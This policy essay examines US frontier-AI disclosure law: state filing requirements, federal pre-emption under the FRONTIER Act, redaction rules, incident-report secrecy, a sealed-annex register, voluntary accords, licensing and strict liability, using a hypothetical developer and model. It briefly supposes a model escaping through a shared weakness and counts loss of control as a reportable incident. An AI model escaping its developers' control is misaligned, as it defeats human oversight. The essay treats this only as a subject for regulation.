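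The climate ruling is not final. The judges split 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Bennett would have blocked even the reports on a company's own emissions, reasoning that investors' interest in a fact doesn't make it commercial speech. A larger panel or the Supreme Court could take up that question. The ruling also doesn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

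### Who may demand the filing, Congress or the states?

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December the president signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

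An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but it can't repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports this argument from Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. That theory applies poorly to filing laws because no federal scheme for frontier safety filings exists yet. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled.

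Political pressure has worked faster than lawsuits. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress, unlike the president, clearly can override state laws in this field. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy.

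New York's register of developers might still survive. It lists offices and owners and contains nothing about catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that it falls outside all three areas. Brackwater would reply that the register is part of a law the sponsors meant to displace.

### Pre-emption without the duties

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on whether section 9 would still limit state law if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace it. If Congress passes the bill as introduced and a court later rules that its transparency reporting requirement unconstitutionally compels speech, section 9 could still stop states from requiring such reports, because American courts usually remove only the invalid part of a statute.

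If a court struck down the federal duties, an identical state duty would fail for the same reason, so the main loss would be any narrower law that a state might write in response. California, for example, might want to require only facts about completed tests, and section 9 would block that law. A court could decide that Congress never wanted the ban without the duties, but it would be safer to add a sentence saying that section 9 ceases to apply if the federal duties are struck down.

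Trahan is reworking the bill, which will have to start again in the new Congress. On 19 November she released an outline with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build other AI systems, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They note that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

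A floor would ease the problem of a court striking down the federal duties, since almost any state law protects people better than no federal duty. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. The original FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, while New York counts it only if someone dies or is injured. New York is stricter on false statements, because it penalises careless claims made anywhere. If courts compare whole laws, they will have to weigh those differences. If they compare clause by clause, developers will have to follow the strictest clause from each state, which is close to the patchwork the industry wants to escape.

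Butler told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that ordinary rules could settle any remaining direct conflicts. If Congress did that, few states would have a reason to go further. Companies would get something close to the single standard they want, but it would be stricter than most of them would choose.

### How much can developers black out?

New York lets a developer remove information from its published documents if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

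Suppose one of Heron's tests produced a partial recipe for a dangerous pathogen. Brackwater should remove the recipe. It might also want to remove Heron's score, arguing that a high score could attract terrorists. And it might call its limit for that score a trade secret, which would hide that it had raised the limit from 10 points to 15. A reader would see three redactions, each with a reasonable-sounding explanation.

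New York's act doesn't require Brackwater to send its office an unredacted copy, so nobody outside the company routinely checks whether those explanations are honest. The federal FRONTIER Act is clearly better on this point because it would give the regulator an unredacted copy. An official could then see that one of the redactions hid a number that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Assessment reports and supporting materials would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

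But the federal bill adds a ground for redaction that New York lacks, the protection of "risk-prevention mechanisms". This is reasonable because a published description of Heron's safeguards could help people defeat them. A broad reading, though, would let Brackwater hide most of what an outside expert would need to judge whether the safeguards work.

### Should incident reports stay secret?

New York's public-records exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries also covers copies that the office passes to other agencies. Secrecy makes sense in the first days after an incident. If a model has escaped through a weakness that other companies share, publishing the details before those companies fix it would help attackers.

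But the exemption never expires. A report on a weakness that everyone fixed in 2027 will still be secret in 2037, when researchers could use it to learn how such failures happen. Anonymised yearly totals won't replace the full report. A better rule would publish each report after a fixed period, say 18 months, unless the office explained why the danger remained.

The exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports "pursuant to section" 1421, but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are open to public-records requests. The argument would probably fail, because the act elsewhere requires the office to receive them confidentially, but the legislature could rule it out by correcting the section number.

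### A public entry with a sealed annex

A register could divide each filing into a public entry and an annex that only authorised officials can read. Here is how Brackwater's filing on Heron might look.

| Subject | Public entry | Sealed annex |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name, offices, large owners | Contacts' direct numbers |
| Tests | Tests run, dates, model version, scores, limits and changes to them | Prompts, Heron's answers, laboratory instructions |
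| Security of the weights | Who reviewed it, when, and whether serious problems remain | The weaknesses |
| Incidents | Date of the event, date of discovery, type, whether Brackwater has fixed the cause | How it happened and whose systems it affected |
| Redactions | One line on each | The full text |

Dividing a filing into a public part and a confidential annex works well for the pathogen test, because the recipe goes in the annex while the score and the raised limit stay public. It also helps officials notice when a company tells the public one thing and the regulator another, because they can compare the two parts.

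The register could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that a standard program computes from the file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the code, so if a court opened the annex in 2030, anyone could confirm that it was the document Brackwater filed in 2027.

A serious weakness of the design is that an office holding every frontier developer's annexes would be an excellent target for spies and thieves. The most dangerous material, such as the recipe, should therefore stay with the developer, where officials can inspect it. The annex would contain only a description and a fingerprint of that material.

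Companies will also try to move embarrassing facts into the annex. To prevent this, the legislature should list what belongs in the public entry and make developers apply to seal anything on that list. Letting developers decide what to seal would recreate the problem with redactions.

Sealing a filing may not remove the free-speech problem. A law that makes Brackwater write down an opinion about catastrophic risk compels it to speak even if only one official reads the result. The state should have a stronger case for requiring the public entry, because it consists mostly of facts about the company's own conduct.

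### A promise to the president, or a regulator the industry runs

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The accord needed no vote and raises no question of compelled speech. It also calls for an outside auditor, which New York's law doesn't. But a company can stay out or leave without penalty, and Tarn isn't a party. A state could still use its general law on deceptive business practices, as Florida has against OpenAI, to sue a signatory that lied to the public about keeping its promises. It would probably have no grounds to sue one that openly stopped keeping them.

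Some leading AI companies want a self-regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The law firm King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Such a body could pay engineers more and update its rules faster than a state office can.

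FINRA works partly because brokers generally have to join it to do business with the public. An AI body with the same power could require filings from every member, so filing would still be compulsory, but the documents would go to a different office. Without compulsory membership, the body would be closer to the White House accord. Its small membership would also be a problem, because a body with eight members might depend on each for an eighth of its budget, while FINRA has thousands of member firms and can afford to lose one. Ball's plan for competing private certifiers has a similar weakness.

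### Approval before release

A licence has a major advantage over a filing because it lets officials stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone, whereas they only learn from a filing what the developer has already decided to release.

Few current American proposals would let the government block a model's release. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for the highest-risk activities. Senator Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency access to a model for 21 days but no power to stop its release. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

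The FRONTIER Act would create a limited power of that kind. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one that only the developer's staff use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

If Brackwater challenged an emergency order at a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas an applicant for a licence has to justify its own model. The government would need good evidence at short notice, and most of it would be inside the company. Filings would give the Secretary some initial evidence, so an emergency power is a reason to have them.

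Nobody can yet specify a test that reliably separates safe frontier models from dangerous ones, so under licensing, officials would refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. Approving a model would also create much stronger false reassurance than registering it.

### Strict liability without any forms

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, contains no filing requirement. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The bill would make a frontier developer liable for catastrophic harm that its model caused, however careful the developer had been. Victims could sue directly and, if several developers had contributed to the model, recover the full amount from any of them.

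In one useful way, the model bill defines harm more broadly than the state filing laws do. It adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over 12 months, with a threshold of 100, whereas the state laws count only single incidents.

Strict liability is attractive because it needs no office to read reports, compels no speech, and gives Brackwater a reason to run a seventh test if the test is worth more than it costs. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would probably not affect it, because strict liability does not concern transparency, audits or incident reporting.

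Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If Brackwater could raise $2 billion before going bankrupt, a $500 billion disaster would cost it the same as a $2 billion one. The model bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance. The victims would also have to prove that Heron caused the harm. The best evidence would often be Brackwater's own records of what Heron could do, but the bill doesn't require the company to keep any.
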